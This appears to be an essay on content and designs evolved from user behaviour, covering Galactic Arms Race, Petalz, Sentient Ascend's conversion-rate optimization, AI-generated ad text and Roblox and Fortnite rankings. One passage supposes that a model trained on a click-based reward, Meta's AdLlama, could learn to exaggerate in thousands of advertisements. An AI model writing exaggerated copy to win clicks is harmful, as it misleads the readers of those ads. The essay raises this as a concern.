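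Suppose one gun is beautiful and deadly, and another is ugly and weak. A player who cares only about looks and a player who cares only about winning will both fire the first gun. To tell them apart, the game would have to offer a beautiful weak gun and an ugly strong one. Even then, a player who prefers the beautiful gun might use the strong one to stay alive, and the program would count that as a preference for power.

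The way Galactic Arms Race builds its guns makes it harder to tell whether players favour a gun for its effectiveness or its looks. One network sets both the movement and the colour of the particles, so a mutation in a shared node can change both. If a mutation produces an effective wall of particles that happens to be green, players who want the wall will also spread the green, whether or not they like it. Movement is also a large part of how a gun looks, so a wall may be popular because it stops bullets or because it looks impressive in front of the ship.

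The limited evidence is mixed on whether players chose guns for their looks or their tactical use. Players made about 38 kills for every death, which suggests that most fights were easy enough to leave some room to choose a gun for its looks. But the paper describes a tactical use for eight of the nine popular styles, and only the squiggle guns appear to have been popular just for their looks. Those descriptions come from the developers, however, and players may have had other reasons.

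A partial test would be fairly easy. The game could copy a gun, change only its colours, and give the two versions at random to people fighting aliens. Colours don't affect damage, so any consistent difference in firing would have to come from the guns' looks. This would not measure how much people enjoy the shape of a spray, because changing the shape also changes what it hits.

Why players fire a gun matters most when the game changes. If the designers add enemies that can get around walls, players who used wall guns for protection will want something else, while those who liked watching the walls will still want them. The designers can't tell from the earlier record of shots how many players are in each group.

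### Abilities that evolve by frequency of use

For *In Search of Patterns* (2012), Pantaleev built a small role-playing game in which an ability's fitness depends only on how often players use it. Hastings and colleagues take frequent use as a sign of enjoyment, but Pantaleev assumes that players will use whichever ability is most effective in a given situation.

The game is entirely text. Two players fight each other, each commanding four characters with four abilities apiece. Every ability has one benefit and one drawback, such as raising an ally's armour while draining the user's magic. The benefit and the drawback each have a target, a size, a duration and a parameter they change, such as health regeneration or speed. Together, these eight values are the ability's genotype.

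After each battle, the program picks parent abilities with probability proportional to their fitness. It builds each new ability by taking some values from one parent and some from another, and occasionally mutates the result. Players can then replace abilities they already have with any of the new ones. Characters begin with a mixture of random abilities and ones modelled on familiar roles, such as healer or fighter, but the role-based ones cannot become parents.

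Before offering a new ability, the program compares the worth of its benefit with that of its drawback and adjusts their sizes if necessary. Without this check, evolution could produce huge benefits with no drawback. The first version of this step had a flaw that let players collect abilities that attacked the enemy's health regeneration (the health a character gains at each tick of the game clock) and give up anything except their own health in return. This may have worked so well partly because, under the published rules, armour and dodging protect only against ordinary attacks. Pantaleev writes that the strategy beat many others but was not completely dominant, and he changed the balancing function in response.

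We would expect this if players use whatever wins. Their use led evolution toward a weakness in the rules, which the designer had to notice and fix. Galactic Arms Race avoids some of this trouble by giving every gun the same strength. Neither game's designer relies on players' choices alone to limit power.

After the change, four people played six games, averaging about fourteen battles each. One tactic that emerged was to stack long-lasting effects. A character can use an ability only once every ten ticks, but an effect can last any length of time, so the effects of repeated uses can overlap. Suppose one ability drains 3 health per tick for 10 ticks, and another drains 1 per tick for 100 ticks. If a character uses the same ability every ten ticks, the short effect does 30 damage in the first ten ticks and the long one does 10. After 50 ticks both have done 150. After 100 ticks the long effect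 has done 550 and the short one 300.

Surviving until the long-lasting effects take over is difficult, and players often sacrificed two or more of their four characters to do it. A character at zero health can no longer act, but the effects already in place continue, which limited the loss. In an extreme version, an ability gave a long-lasting benefit and immediately reduced its user's health to zero.

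Players then found a counter to this. When a character runs out of magic, all the effects the character has created disappear, so players came to prize abilities that attacked or protected the supply of magic. In this game, human opponents did produce the kind of counter-move that the balance claim for Galactic Arms Race depends on.

The self-sacrifice tactic also exposes a problem with counting uses. A character who is out of action can't use an ability again in that battle. In a fight lasting 100 ticks, a minor healing ability might be used ten times and the sacrifice once, even if the sacrifice decides the outcome. The sacrifice would then be a tenth as likely to become a parent. If it persisted anyway, that was probably because players chose to keep it between battles, with little help from its fitness score.

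With so few people, the test can show only that these tactics are possible in this game. The players averaged three games each, so they had time to learn the rules and copy one another. They might have discovered the same tactics with random abilities, because the advantages come from the rules about duration, health and magic. Pantaleev reports no comparison with random abilities and no count of how often each tactic appeared or won. He calls the results preliminary and acknowledges that the patterns may come from this game's mechanics.

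McDuffee and Pantaleev later applied the idea to a first-person shooter, *Team Blockhead Wars*. A weapon's fitness combines how long players equip it with how many kills they make with it, so a gun that wins fights scores higher even if its owner doesn't enjoy using it. The developers at first dismissed a gun whose bullets flew more slowly than its owner could run, because players kept running into their own shots. A few generations later, a version with high damage and a very large magazine was excellent for filling a hallway with bullets so that no enemy could approach from behind. Only the developers had tried the game by then, so the finding is some evidence of what the search can discover, but very little evidence of what other players would want.

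## Petalz: breeding, displaying and selling evolved flowers

Petalz is a Facebook game about growing flowers on a balcony. It has no combat, so players have no tactical reason to prefer one flower to another, and their choices should be better evidence of taste than the choice of a gun in a shooting game. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, a 2023 survey, lists Petalz alongside Galactic Arms Race as a prominent example of a game that evolves content with neural networks. Petalz players select the parents of new flowers by hand, whereas in Galactic Arms Race a program selects parents by counting shots.

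In *Petalz*, Risi, Lehman and colleagues (2015) describe the finished game, which a team of six had been developing for over three years. Selection in the game is only partly implicit. Each player deliberately breeds the flowers on their own balcony, but which flowers spread through the community depends on what players buy, display and breed from next, and they don't have to think about the community when they make those choices.

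### How the network draws a flower

A Petalz flower begins as a circle that a CPPN deforms. For each angle around the centre, the program gives the network the angle and a distance of zero, and the network outputs how far the flower extends in that direction. The program then feeds in the points between the centre and the edge to get their colours.

The network receives sin(6θ) instead of the angle θ because a circle bent in arbitrary ways would often look more like a blot than a flower. Suppose the flower's edge lies at a distance of 1 + 0.3 sin(6θ) from the centre. The sine peaks six times around the circle, which gives six petals that reach out to 1.3, with dips to 0.7 between them. If a mutation squares the sine, the edge moves to 1 + 0.3 sin²(6θ). The square peaks twice as often, so the flower has twelve shallower petals. Most flowers in the game have a multiple of six petals for this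 reason.

The program draws each flower in layers, with smaller layers on top of larger ones, to imitate the inner and outer parts of a real bloom. The same network draws every layer, but it also takes the layer's number as an input, so the inner petals can differ from the outer ones while still looking related.

Risi and colleagues chose six repetitions because the results looked best at the size of the game's flowers. An even number also saves time because the program can draw a quarter of the flower and copy it to the other three quarters. Real flowers commonly have three or five petals, but Petalz players will almost certainly never breed a five-petalled one. Players can evolve only what the designers' choices allow, as in Galactic Arms Race, where the strength of the guns is fixed.

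### Choosing parents and passing flowers on

Hovering over a flower opens a menu. The player can pollinate the flower, which produces mutated offspring, or cross-pollinate it with another flower, which combines the two networks. Cloning makes exact copies. Each action produces up to five seedlings. These are miniatures of the adult flowers, so the player can see roughly how each will look before planting it. A planted seedling takes up to several minutes to grow.

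Players select flowers explicitly, which gives them more control than they have over the guns in Galactic Arms Race. They can clone a flower they like to keep it unchanged, whereas that game never releases the same offspring twice. The menu also shows the flower's family tree and its four main contributors, whose balconies the player can visit.

From the same menu, players can store the flower, post it to a friend's Facebook wall or put it up for sale. Visitors to a balcony can water or "like" its flowers. The game has no fitness score for these actions to affect. A flower's descendants spread beyond its breeder's balcony mainly when another player buys its seeds and breeds from them.

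Suppose Ana breeds a dark, spiky flower and sells it to Ben, who wants something to fill an empty pot. Ben later pollinates it, likes one of the seedlings, and lists that for sale. He didn't intend to make dark, spiky flowers more common, but by buying Ana's flower he gave it a second garden to reproduce in. The market thus influences which flowers reproduce, as the fitness score does for weapons in Galactic Arms Race. This is implicit selection only in a loose sense, because no program infers anything from the purchase.

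Likes have a less direct effect, because a flower has descendants only if players breed from it. Players can sort the market by likes, as well as by price or listing date, so a flower with many likes is easier to find. If this leads to more sales, the flower will probably have more descendants.

### What a purchase reveals

Sellers set their own prices, from 10 to 9,999 coins, and pay a tenth of the price to list a flower for up to six days. Risi and colleagues intend this fee to discourage players from flooding the market with poor flowers. But because the fee is proportional to the price, a seller who cares only about coins will gain on average from any listing with more than a 10% chance of selling. The fee therefore discourages overpricing more than it discourages poor quality. A player can still list a hundred dull flowers at the minimum price for one coin each.

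Players earn coins by growing flowers and doing other things in the game, and they can spend them on pots, backgrounds and decorations as well as flowers. Buying a flower leaves them with less for everything else, so a player who pays 164 coins for one values it at least that much at the time. Liking a flower takes one click and uses no coins.

Research on ordinary shopping suggests that people are willing to pay less when they have to spend real money. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay for a product with what they would pay when the money was real. People overstated the amount by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products. One probable reason is that a budget limits only real spending.

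Petalz coins are not real money, though. A player who has grown hundreds of flowers may have more coins than they can use, while a newcomer could take a long time to earn the same amount a flower sells for. Sales also depend on price, so a program that used sales as its measure of fitness would breed from the cheapest flowers as well as the best ones.

A purchase also doesn't show why the buyer wanted the flower. Risi and colleagues point out that a player may buy a flower to breed variants of it rather than because it is pleasing, and they found that buyers often bred the flowers they bought further and sold the results. Reselling became much more important in CryptoKitties, a game released in 2017 in which players breed cartoon cats and record their ownership on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *Fairness in ERC token markets* (2021) explains that players choose two parent cats, pay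 a fee in cryptocurrency to breed them, and can sell valuable cats at a profit.

Serada (2023), in *Does #selling sell?*, analysed about 100,000 lines of sellers' messages from the first two years of CryptoKitties. A cat's value in these messages came partly from traits the developers had defined and partly from uses players had discovered in breeding and collecting. The rest was sales talk, such as "super rare". The most active 1% of sellers (25 accounts) posted 40% of the lines. The market grew explosively and soon collapsed, according to *CryptoKitties Transaction Network Analysis*. Buyers who hope to resell a cat decide what to pay based on what they expect others to pay, and may not care for the cat at all. Resale is probably a weaker motive in Petalz, where players pay in virtual coins, but a flower's price can still include what the buyer hopes to earn from its offspring.

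The one thing Petalz players can buy with real money is a solid model of a flower, made by a commercial 3D-printing service. Risi and colleagues write that people appear willing to buy these models, but 24 flowers had been printed when they wrote, and they and their colleagues had ordered most of them. The feature was new, so the figure doesn't rule out later demand, but it is weak evidence that players valued the flowers enough to spend money on them.

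### Four months with 22 players

Risi and colleagues tested the market for four months with 22 players, including the five authors. The players bred 3,703 flowers and made 826 listings and 241 sales. The figures for unsold listings in this table were calculated from the published averages.

| | All listings | Sold | Unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 826 | 241 | 585 |
| Average price in coins | 217 | 164 | 239 |
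| Average likes | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

About 29% of listings sold, well above the 10% that sellers needed to break even. But at the average price, fees on 826 listings still come to about 17,900 coins, or 45% of the 39,555 coins that buyers paid.

Sold flowers were cheaper than unsold ones and had more likes. Risi and colleagues conclude that players placed a higher value on flowers they found more appealing. They may well be right, but players who sorted the market by likes could also find liked flowers more easily. Some of the likes may also have come after the sale, because the figures are from a snapshot at the end of the test.

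The totals also don't seem to match. An average of 0.04 likes across 3,703 flowers makes about 150 likes, but 0.36 across 826 listings makes almost 300. Players most likely listed some well-liked flowers more than once, so the same likes were counted several times. If so, a few popular flowers could account for much of the difference between 0.64 and 0.36.

Comparing displayed flowers with all flowers is even less informative. Players give likes when they visit one another's balconies, so a flower in storage has little chance of getting any, however appealing it is. Flowers on balconies had 0.5 likes on average, compared with 0.04 for all flowers, and Risi and colleagues take this as a sign that players tended to display the more appealing ones.

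There is better evidence that players built on one another's work. Some 73% of the flowers on balconies were descended from other users' flowers, even though players could ignore the market or start from the game's permanent set. On average, seven people, a third of the whole group, had contributed to each balcony flower. These flowers were on average 103 generations removed from the ones that seeded the game, far beyond Takagi's usual limit for one person judging alone. Only about seven of those generations came after the flower's line had last passed through the market. Most of what a player displayed therefore resulted from other people's choices, usually made with the seedlings in front of them.

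Random choices could have produced similar figures, as with the long lineages of guns, so these figures don't show that the market picked out the better flowers. One way to find out would be to ask people who had never played the game which of two flowers they preferred, one descended from a sold flower and the other from an unsold flower listed at the same price.

Even in this small group, a few people had a large effect. One player bred 1,206 flowers, almost a third of the total, and another made 71 of the 241 purchases. Neither was an author. The authors also had an obvious interest in keeping the market busy. Risi and colleagues took the amount of breeding as a sign that breeding was a significant attraction, but it is the main thing to do in Petalz, and growing new flowers earns coins. The test is good evidence that players will use such a market and build on what they buy, but we can't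 learn much from it about how ordinary Facebook players behave.

When the 2015 paper appeared, Petalz had over 1,900 registered users and 38,646 unique evolved flowers. That is about 20 flowers per user, compared with 155 for the average tester, so probably many users tried the game only briefly. The paper doesn't report how many were still playing or repeat the market analysis for this much larger group.

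### Eighty species to collect

The market gave players a reason to breed flowers for each other, but Risi and colleagues decided that the game also needed a measure of progress to keep people playing. They had in mind games such as Pokémon and Pocket Frogs, where players try to complete a collection. An evolving game has no ready-made list of things to collect, because its content doesn't come in categories. Every flower that isn't a clone is unique, so getting more flowers doesn't bring a player any closer to a complete collection.

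*Automatically Categorizing Procedurally Generated Content for Collecting Games*, by Risi, Lehman and colleagues, describes how they created the categories with a self-organizing map, a grid of cells that each contain a template that changes during training. The Petalz grid has 5 rows and 16 columns, which makes 80 templates, one for each "species". The training set was 2,000 varied flowers that players had bred. The program shrank each flower to a black-and-white picture of 50 by 50 pixels and, since the flowers are symmetrical, used only a quarter of it, or 625 numbers.

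At each step of training, the program finds the template closest to a flower and moves it part of the way toward that flower. Templates in neighbouring cells move too, but not as far. Suppose a pixel has the value 1 in the flower and 0.2 in the closest template. If that template moves half the distance, its pixel changes to 0.6. If a neighbour's pixel also starts at 0.2 but the neighbour moves a tenth of the distance, its pixel changes to 0.28. The moves get smaller as training continues, and eventually the grid holds 80 typical shapes, with similar ones next to each other. The program then assigns each new flower to the species whose template it most resembles.

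The team also tried grouping flowers by the differences between their networks. Some groups contained flowers that looked nothing alike, because a small change to a network sometimes transforms the flower it produces. The groups based on pictures looked much more coherent, so the team used them as the species in the game.

Whenever a player breeds a new species, a chart appears with that flower highlighted. The chart also shows the templates for species the player hasn't found, so the player can look at a missing shape and try to breed toward it. Players had little reason to do this before the chart was added, because they had no record of what was missing.

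The chart changes which flowers are worth breeding. Without it, a player who loves one flower has good reason to keep pollinating it and choosing the best seedling. But a twentieth variation on that flower adds nothing to the chart, so a player who wants to fill it does better to cross the flower with something quite different. A player who breeds for colour may make no progress at all, because the black-and-white pictures don't show hue. The chart also has no room for new kinds of flower, because the program assigns every flower, however strange, to one of the 80 existing species.

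It may also affect the market. Risi and colleagues suggest that flowers from hard-to-find species will gain value, and that players may feel prouder of them. If so, a player might pay 500 coins for a flower they think is ugly, because its offspring could fill a gap in the chart. Since the purchase costs coins, it would still be good evidence that the player wanted the flower, but no longer that they liked how it looked.

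### Keeping people playing

The designers were open about wanting to hold players' attention. In *Combining Search-Based Procedural Content Generation and Social Gaming*, Risi, Lehman and colleagues (2012) write that continually generating content engages players for longer and reduces the burden on developers. According to the 2015 paper, many casual games are free and make their money from advertising or in-game purchases, so their developers have a reason not to provide a definite ending. The developers then need a constant supply of new content, and players will get bored if it is only superficially new. Petalz players make much of this content themselves, which Risi and colleagues present as a practical alternative to continually paying professionals.

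Engagement was therefore one of the aims of the design, but nothing in Petalz automatically adjusts the flowers to keep people playing for longer. Players still choose the parents. The designers influence them from outside, by deciding which choices count as progress. A chart of 80 species is also a slightly odd way to keep people playing forever, because a dedicated player could complete it. (The designers could always train a larger map.)

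According to the 2014 paper on species, without the collecting goal a user has "little purpose beyond indulging their own aesthetic preferences". This makes sense as a point about what keeps people playing, but if the aim is for people to direct the evolution of flowers, they should be indulging those preferences.

### Wider search or borrowed goals?

Rewarding variety could help players find flowers they like. Offspring resemble their parents, so someone who always breeds from a favourite may never see most of what the game can produce. The chart shows them other possibilities and gives them a reason to try some. They may well discover a new favourite, which other players can buy and breed from.

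It could also replace the aims players already had. Someone who came to breed delicate blue flowers may spend their evenings hunting for species 63, then throw the flower away once it has filled its place on the chart. Risi and colleagues point out that many players enjoy a concrete goal. A player who knowingly chooses to collect species may be happy doing so, but their breeding now follows the designers' definition of variety.

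Which effect is stronger probably depends on how full the chart is. If every new flower were equally likely to belong to any of the 80 species, a player would need about 55 flowers on average to find the first 40 species and about 340 more to find the rest, including 80 for the last one. Real breeding is not random, and rare species would take even longer to find, but the pattern should be similar. Early on, players can breed whatever they like and still find new species by accident. Later, they will make progress only if they look for particular shapes, and this is when they are most likely to breed for the chart instead of following their own preferences.

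Aiming for a particular shape may not be a good way to reach it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley took pictures that Picbreeder visitors had bred, including a skull and a butterfly, and set them as targets for an automated search with the same algorithm. The search failed to find them again. The intermediate pictures on the way to a skull may look nothing like one, so a search that always keeps the closest match discards them. People are more flexible than that program, and Petalz players can buy a flower that is already close to the species they need. Even so, a player who pursues one missing species may do worse than one who keeps breeding whatever looks interesting.

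Studies of badges on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, give some idea of how many people might chase such a goal. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) examined users who earned a badge for voting on 600 questions. In the days before they earned it, these users on average voted on more questions and on fewer answers, which did not count toward the 600. After they earned it, their question voting fell almost immediately to near its earlier level.

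*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) showed that part of this rise is a statistical artefact. Users are more likely to reach their 600th vote on a day when they vote a lot, so lining up everyone's records by the day they earned the badge produces a bump even if the badge has no effect. In later data on 6,916 people who earned the same badge, about 20% sharply increased their voting beforehand, and most of these then almost stopped. More than 40% showed no response to the badge.

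If Petalz players responded to the chart of missing shapes much as voters responded to the badge, a minority would have pursued it intensely while many others kept breeding what they liked. An average across all players would hide this difference. The comparison is imperfect, because breeding flowers is a different activity from voting on questions, and a visible chart may be more tempting than a distant badge. The voting example also shows how a designer's goal can distort a usage signal, since a vote cast to earn a badge looks the same as one cast because the question was good.

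As far as the published papers show, no one measured either of the possible effects on Petalz players. The papers' results on species cover only how well the program grouped the flowers, not how many species players found, whether players bred more varied flowers after the chart appeared, or whether they stayed with the game longer. The 22-player test came before the chart and could have served as a baseline, but the later users were a different and much larger group.

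The designers could have answered much of this from the game's own records. They could have given the chart to a random half of new players and used the same 80 categories to count how many species each half bred per hundred flowers. They could also have checked what players did with the flowers that filled gaps in the chart. If players displayed those flowers and bred from them, the chart had probably helped them find things they liked. If most of the flowers stayed in storage, players were probably breeding them just to complete the set.

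## Web pages evolved from visitors' clicks and purchases

Sentient Ascend was a commercial program that redesigned web pages while people were visiting them. Sentient Technologies, a San Francisco company, launched it in September 2016 for businesses that wanted more visitors to buy something or sign up. The program showed different versions of a page to different visitors, counted how many did what the business wanted, and bred new versions from the ones that did best.

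Marketers call the action they want a visitor to take a conversion. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) gives purchases, registrations and clicks on a particular link as examples, and puts the typical conversion rate of a shopping site at 2% to 4% of visitors within 30 days. In the original version of Ascend, a page's fitness is its conversion rate. Because the program infers this rate from what visitors do and normally shows each visitor only one design, it avoids the user fatigue that limits other interactive evolution.

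### Turning a page into a genome

A designer using Ascend lists the parts of a page that may change, such as the headline, the button colour and the background image, and the values each part can take. A page's genome is its list of values, one for each part. In one of the paper's examples, 13 parts with two to four values each allow about 1.1 million pages.

Suppose one page has the genome "Request Info, green button, photo" and another has "Get Started, white button, no photo". Crossing them might produce "Get Started, green button, photo". A mutation might then turn the button red, but only if the designer has listed red as an option. Ascend looks for good combinations of things that people have already made, so it can't write a new headline or draw a new picture.

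Combinations matter because a white button may stand out on a dark background and disappear on a pale one. Designers usually rely on A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results. If they test the white button on a pale page, they will reject it and may never learn that it works on a dark one. Evolution can test the white button and the dark background together.

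Ascend can also make the same mistake. It starts from the existing page and changes one element at a time, because a population of random pages would lose the business sales. A white button is therefore first tested on the pale page. If it does badly enough there to be eliminated, only a later mutation can bring it back.

### Why the worse page sometimes wins

In each generation, the existing pages produce as many new pages as there are already, and pages with higher fitness are more likely to be parents. The program then gives every page, old or new, a fixed number of visitors, such as 2,000, and discards the worse half. Surviving pages receive more visitors in the next round, so the program collects more data on the designs it keeps. Someone who returns on the same day sees the same design.

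Even 2,000 visitors produce few conversions, so chance can strongly affect which page gets more of them. Suppose page A has a true conversion rate of 5%, page B has one of 6%, and each gets 1,000 visitors. On average, A will have 50 conversions and B will have 60. But the difference has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 10, which is as large as the expected difference. Page A will get more conversions than B about 15% of the time, and the two will tie about 2% of the time. The chance that A gets more conversions falls to about 8% with 2,000 visitors each and to almost zero with 10,000 each.

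An A/B test would need about 8,100 visitors per page to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Evolution can work with fewer because some comparisons can be wrong as long as better pages leave more descendants on average. A page that survives by luck is tested again on new visitors.

Choosing the final winner is harder, because the best score among many pages is probably partly luck. Suppose 37 pages all have a true conversion rate of 5.61% and get 2,000 visitors each. The luckiest will typically convert about 6.7% of its visitors, which looks like an improvement of a fifth but is due to chance. Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Ascend by Evolv* that a winner chosen on weak evidence probably "got lucky with evaluations" and isn't the best page.

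Later versions of the program deal with this in several ways. One is to use the results of a page's parents as a starting estimate. Suppose a new page converts 70 of its first 1,000 visitors, or 7%, and its parents converted 5%. If the program gives the parents' rate the same weight as 1,000 visitors, it estimates the new page's rate at 6%. This works well when offspring perform much like their parents. But the program is meant to find unusually good combinations, and this method will underrate a new page that has one.

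The program also replaces the raw conversion rate with the probability that a page is better than the original. A page with a small but well-tested gain can then score higher than one with a large gain based on a handful of visitors. But because this probability can't exceed 100%, two pages that are both almost certain to beat the original will have nearly the same fitness, even if one improves conversions by 20% and the other by 60%.

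A third change is to send more visitors to promising pages while the test is still running, instead of giving every page the same number. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, do this with bandit methods, which treat the pages like slot machines with unknown payouts. In simulations described in the 2020 article, two of the three methods they tried raised conversion rates by 5% to 10% compared with equal shares. Retesting the best pages from all generations made the choice of a final winner more reliable. However, the simulated visitors had fixed habits, and real visitors' habits change with the season.

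A bandit method can also search combinations of page elements without breeding layouts. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2018) describes one used at Amazon that, after a week, got 21% more conversions than the median layout. The median is an easier standard than a page designers have already refined, since half of the possible layouts beat it.

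### The "ugly widget generator"

The most fully reported test of Ascend ran from September to November 2016 on a site that connects people with online courses. Its search widget, the panel where visitors look for a course, had a conversion rate of 5.61% after designers had refined it with standard testing tools. *Sentient Ascend* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers chose nine elements to vary, which allowed 381,024 combinations. Showing each one to 2,000 visitors would have taken about 200 years with the site's traffic. Ascend tried 111 designs in 60 days, using 599,008 visits.

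The best design had an estimated conversion rate of 8.22%. The same visits had helped to select it, so luck could have inflated the estimate, and the team ran a separate A/B test of the top three designs against the original. In about 6,500 visits, the best one converted 43.5% better than the original, and the other two were 37.1% and 28.2% better. This is good evidence that the evolved page beat the old one, but the size of the gain is uncertain. If the visits were divided equally among the four pages, the result is consistent with a true gain of anywhere from about 10% to 85%.

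The winning designs had bright backgrounds, and the best two also had a white button and black text. They used "Get Started" or "Find my Program" in place of the original "Request Info". The site's designers nicknamed Ascend "the ugly widget generator", which suggests that they wouldn't have chosen these designs themselves. But the test doesn't show that evolution was necessary, because it didn't compare the evolved designs with random combinations from the same list, or with the work of a designer free to try 111 bold ideas.

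The 2020 article makes a partial comparison, in simulation, between evolution and the Taguchi method, which tests a small, balanced set of combinations and assumes that each element has a separate effect. The two methods found equally good pages when that assumption was true and there was plenty of traffic, but evolution found better ones when the elements affected one another. The researchers chose how strongly the simulated elements interacted, so it is unclear how often real pages have such interactions.

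Miikkulainen and colleagues also list 11 commercial tests, with gains ranging from 9% for a payments company to 434% for a seller of classic cars. The median gain is 38%. They don't give baseline rates or numbers of visitors, or report whether a separate A/B test confirmed each gain. They all worked for Sentient, which was selling Ascend, and they chose the examples. It is reasonable to believe that Ascend often improved pages, but the list is a poor guide to what a typical customer could expect.

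### What happened to Ascend

Sentient closed in 2019. A new company, Evolv Technologies, bought Ascend and raised $10 million that year, VentureBeat reported. The company, now called Evolv AI, no longer only recombines elements that designers supply. According to its own history, *From Foundational Innovation to Industry Leadership*, it introduced AI-generated designs in the second half of 2023. The same page credits it with $240 million in extra revenue over two years for a mobile phone operator, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. In 2025, TechIntelPro described an Evolv tool named Cali that can build new page components and revise designs.

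Using a language model removes one of the main limits on the original program. Ascend's designers had to write every headline that evolution could use, and Miikkulainen and colleagues complained that they tended to offer too few options. A language model can write another hundred headlines whenever the old ones stop improving. Its changes are also better informed than random mutations, because it has learned from a huge amount of text what a persuasive headline looks like.

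Coframe, a newer company, describes a similar loop. A customer selects part of a page and a measure to improve, such as the share of visitors who click. The system generates alternatives, tests them on incoming visitors, drops the weak ones and adds new ones. It can also take account of a visitor's demographics or past behaviour. The 2017 paper on Ascend had proposed, as future work, evolving pages continuously and showing different pages to different kinds of visitor. Coframe's documentation also describes adjusting a page to match the advertisement that brought the visitor there.

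Coframe raised $25 million in November 2026, according to TrustList's *Coframe raises $25m Series A to let AI rewrite websites*, which names Dropbox and Block among Coframe's customers. Sina Finance's *CoFrame完成新一轮融资，由Khosla Venture* (2026) reported that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took part in the funding round. The investment shows that people expect such systems to make money, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

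EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) reports a more striking result. A former e-commerce chief executive built a system of AI agents that devises, runs and analyses tests, and all seven of its tests succeeded. At the usual success rate of around 30%, seven successes in a row would happen by chance only about once in 4,600 attempts, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for any one person's record. But the head of a testing company singled out this record as the best he had seen, which makes luck more plausible. The seven wins could also all be small, and the site may have had obvious faults to fix.

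Advertising companies can go further and train the language model that writes the ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such model, AdLlama. The team trained a reward model to score texts, then trained AdLlama to produce texts with high scores. They also ran A/B tests. Everyone on the team worked at Meta, which sells the advertising space.

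Unlike Ascend's method, whose results are lost if a business deletes the evolved page, AdLlama's method changes how a language model writes. Whatever won clicks for past advertisers can therefore influence the text the model offers to the next one. The model could learn to exaggerate, for example, and do so in thousands of advertisements even though no advertiser asked for it.

In Storm's *Who's Buying Who*, a 2026 article published by a company that sells testing software, 11 practitioners said they were happy for AI to draft variants and speed up analysis, but wanted to choose the winners themselves. Eleven people can't represent an industry, and their jobs depend on who makes that choice. Storm also notes that AI agents increasingly browse and compare products for people. If a page also evolves from the agents' clicks, some of the selection will no longer come directly from human behaviour.

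### Whose goal is it?

Players of Galactic Arms Race keep and use the guns they select, whereas a site's owner keeps the improved web page and the money it brings in. Visitors may leave with something worthwhile, such as flowers or a place on a course, but they don't benefit from a more effective button after that.

Fitness therefore reflects the owner's aim, because the owner decides which action counts and visitors' behavior only shows which pages produce it. In the Ascend papers, the "customer" is the business that pays for the software, and the cost of showing people a bad design is the cost to that business. Miikkulainen and colleagues note that owners can also measure conversions by how long people spend on a site or how often they return. An owner who chooses either measure is directly optimizing for engagement.

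The owner's aim can still agree with the visitor's. In the course-search test, about 56 of every 1,000 visitors converted on the old page and about 80 on the new one, so the redesign made the difference for roughly 24 people. Some of them may have wanted a course already but overlooked the old button, so the new page helped them. Others may have responded to what Miikkulainen and colleagues approvingly call a "sense of urgency" and signed up for something they would have turned down after a minute's thought. Either kind of conversion raises the page's fitness by the same amount. The 920 visitors who didn't convert on the new page count the same whether or not its bright design annoyed them.

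An owner who cared about the difference could count only the people who were still taking the course a month later. That count would be closer to what visitors want, but it would make the evolution slower and noisier. If one in five of those who sign up are still there after a month, 2,000 visitors to a page with a 5% conversion rate will produce about 20 successes instead of 100. The random error, as a share of the result, rises from about 10% to 22%, and each generation waits a month for its scores. Clicks arrive immediately and in much larger numbers, so even a well-intentioned owner has a practical reason to select for them.

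## Roblox and Fortnite: player-made games ranked and paid by use

Roblox and Fortnite apply selection by use to whole games. Roblox is an online platform where users make games and play one another's. It had 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). Fortnite, best known for Epic Games' own battle royale shooter, also hosts "islands", games that outside developers build with Epic's tools.

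On Roblox and Fortnite, programs record how people use each game, and these records determine which games other players see and how much the developers earn. Developers then look at what is succeeding and make their own versions of it, so people rather than an algorithm produce the new variants.

### How a game reaches the home page

Roblox says that 90% of game traffic begins on its home page (Tubefilter, 2025). Its guide for developers, *Discovery*, lists eight signals that affect a game's place on that page. The four most important are how often people play a game after seeing it recommended, how often they leave within the first three minutes, how many days they come back, and how long they play. Playing with friends and spending Robux, the platform's currency, carry less weight.

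The signals are averages per user, so a game with few players can outrank one with many. They cover only people who first found the game through the home page's recommendations, so a fan who found it through search doesn't affect its ranking, even by playing every day. Roblox shows a game to some users and, if they play and return, shows it to more people like them, much as Ascend's bandit methods sent more visitors to promising web pages.

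Epic Games tests each new Fortnite island for up to two weeks, according to its *How Discover Works in Fortnite*. Epic's metrics include playtime, return visits and early departures, but also how many people are playing now and how many played in the past week. An island can therefore rise partly because it is already popular.

### Who gets paid

Since July 2025, a Roblox game has earned 5 Robux whenever a paying user plays it for ten minutes in a day, if it is one of the first three games that person opens. Roblox's *Creator Rewards* defines a paying user as someone who has spent at least $9.99 in the past 60 days. Playing for longer earns the developer nothing more. A developer whose game brings in a new or returning user can also receive 35% of the first $100 that person spends on the platform within 60 days.

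Epic instead divides up a pool of money. According to Epic Games' *Engagement Payout in Fortnite Creative*, the pool is 40% of net revenue from Fortnite's item shop and related purchases, and it is shared among Epic's own islands and everyone else's. Aftermath reported that the exact formula isn't public.

| What counts | Roblox ranking | Roblox pay | Fortnite ranking | Fortnite pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
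| Time played | Average per user, up to 60 minutes a day | First 10 minutes a day | Average per session, up to 120 minutes | Active playtime |
| Return visits | Days played, over 28 days | A new payment each day | Share of players who return | Players who return on later days |
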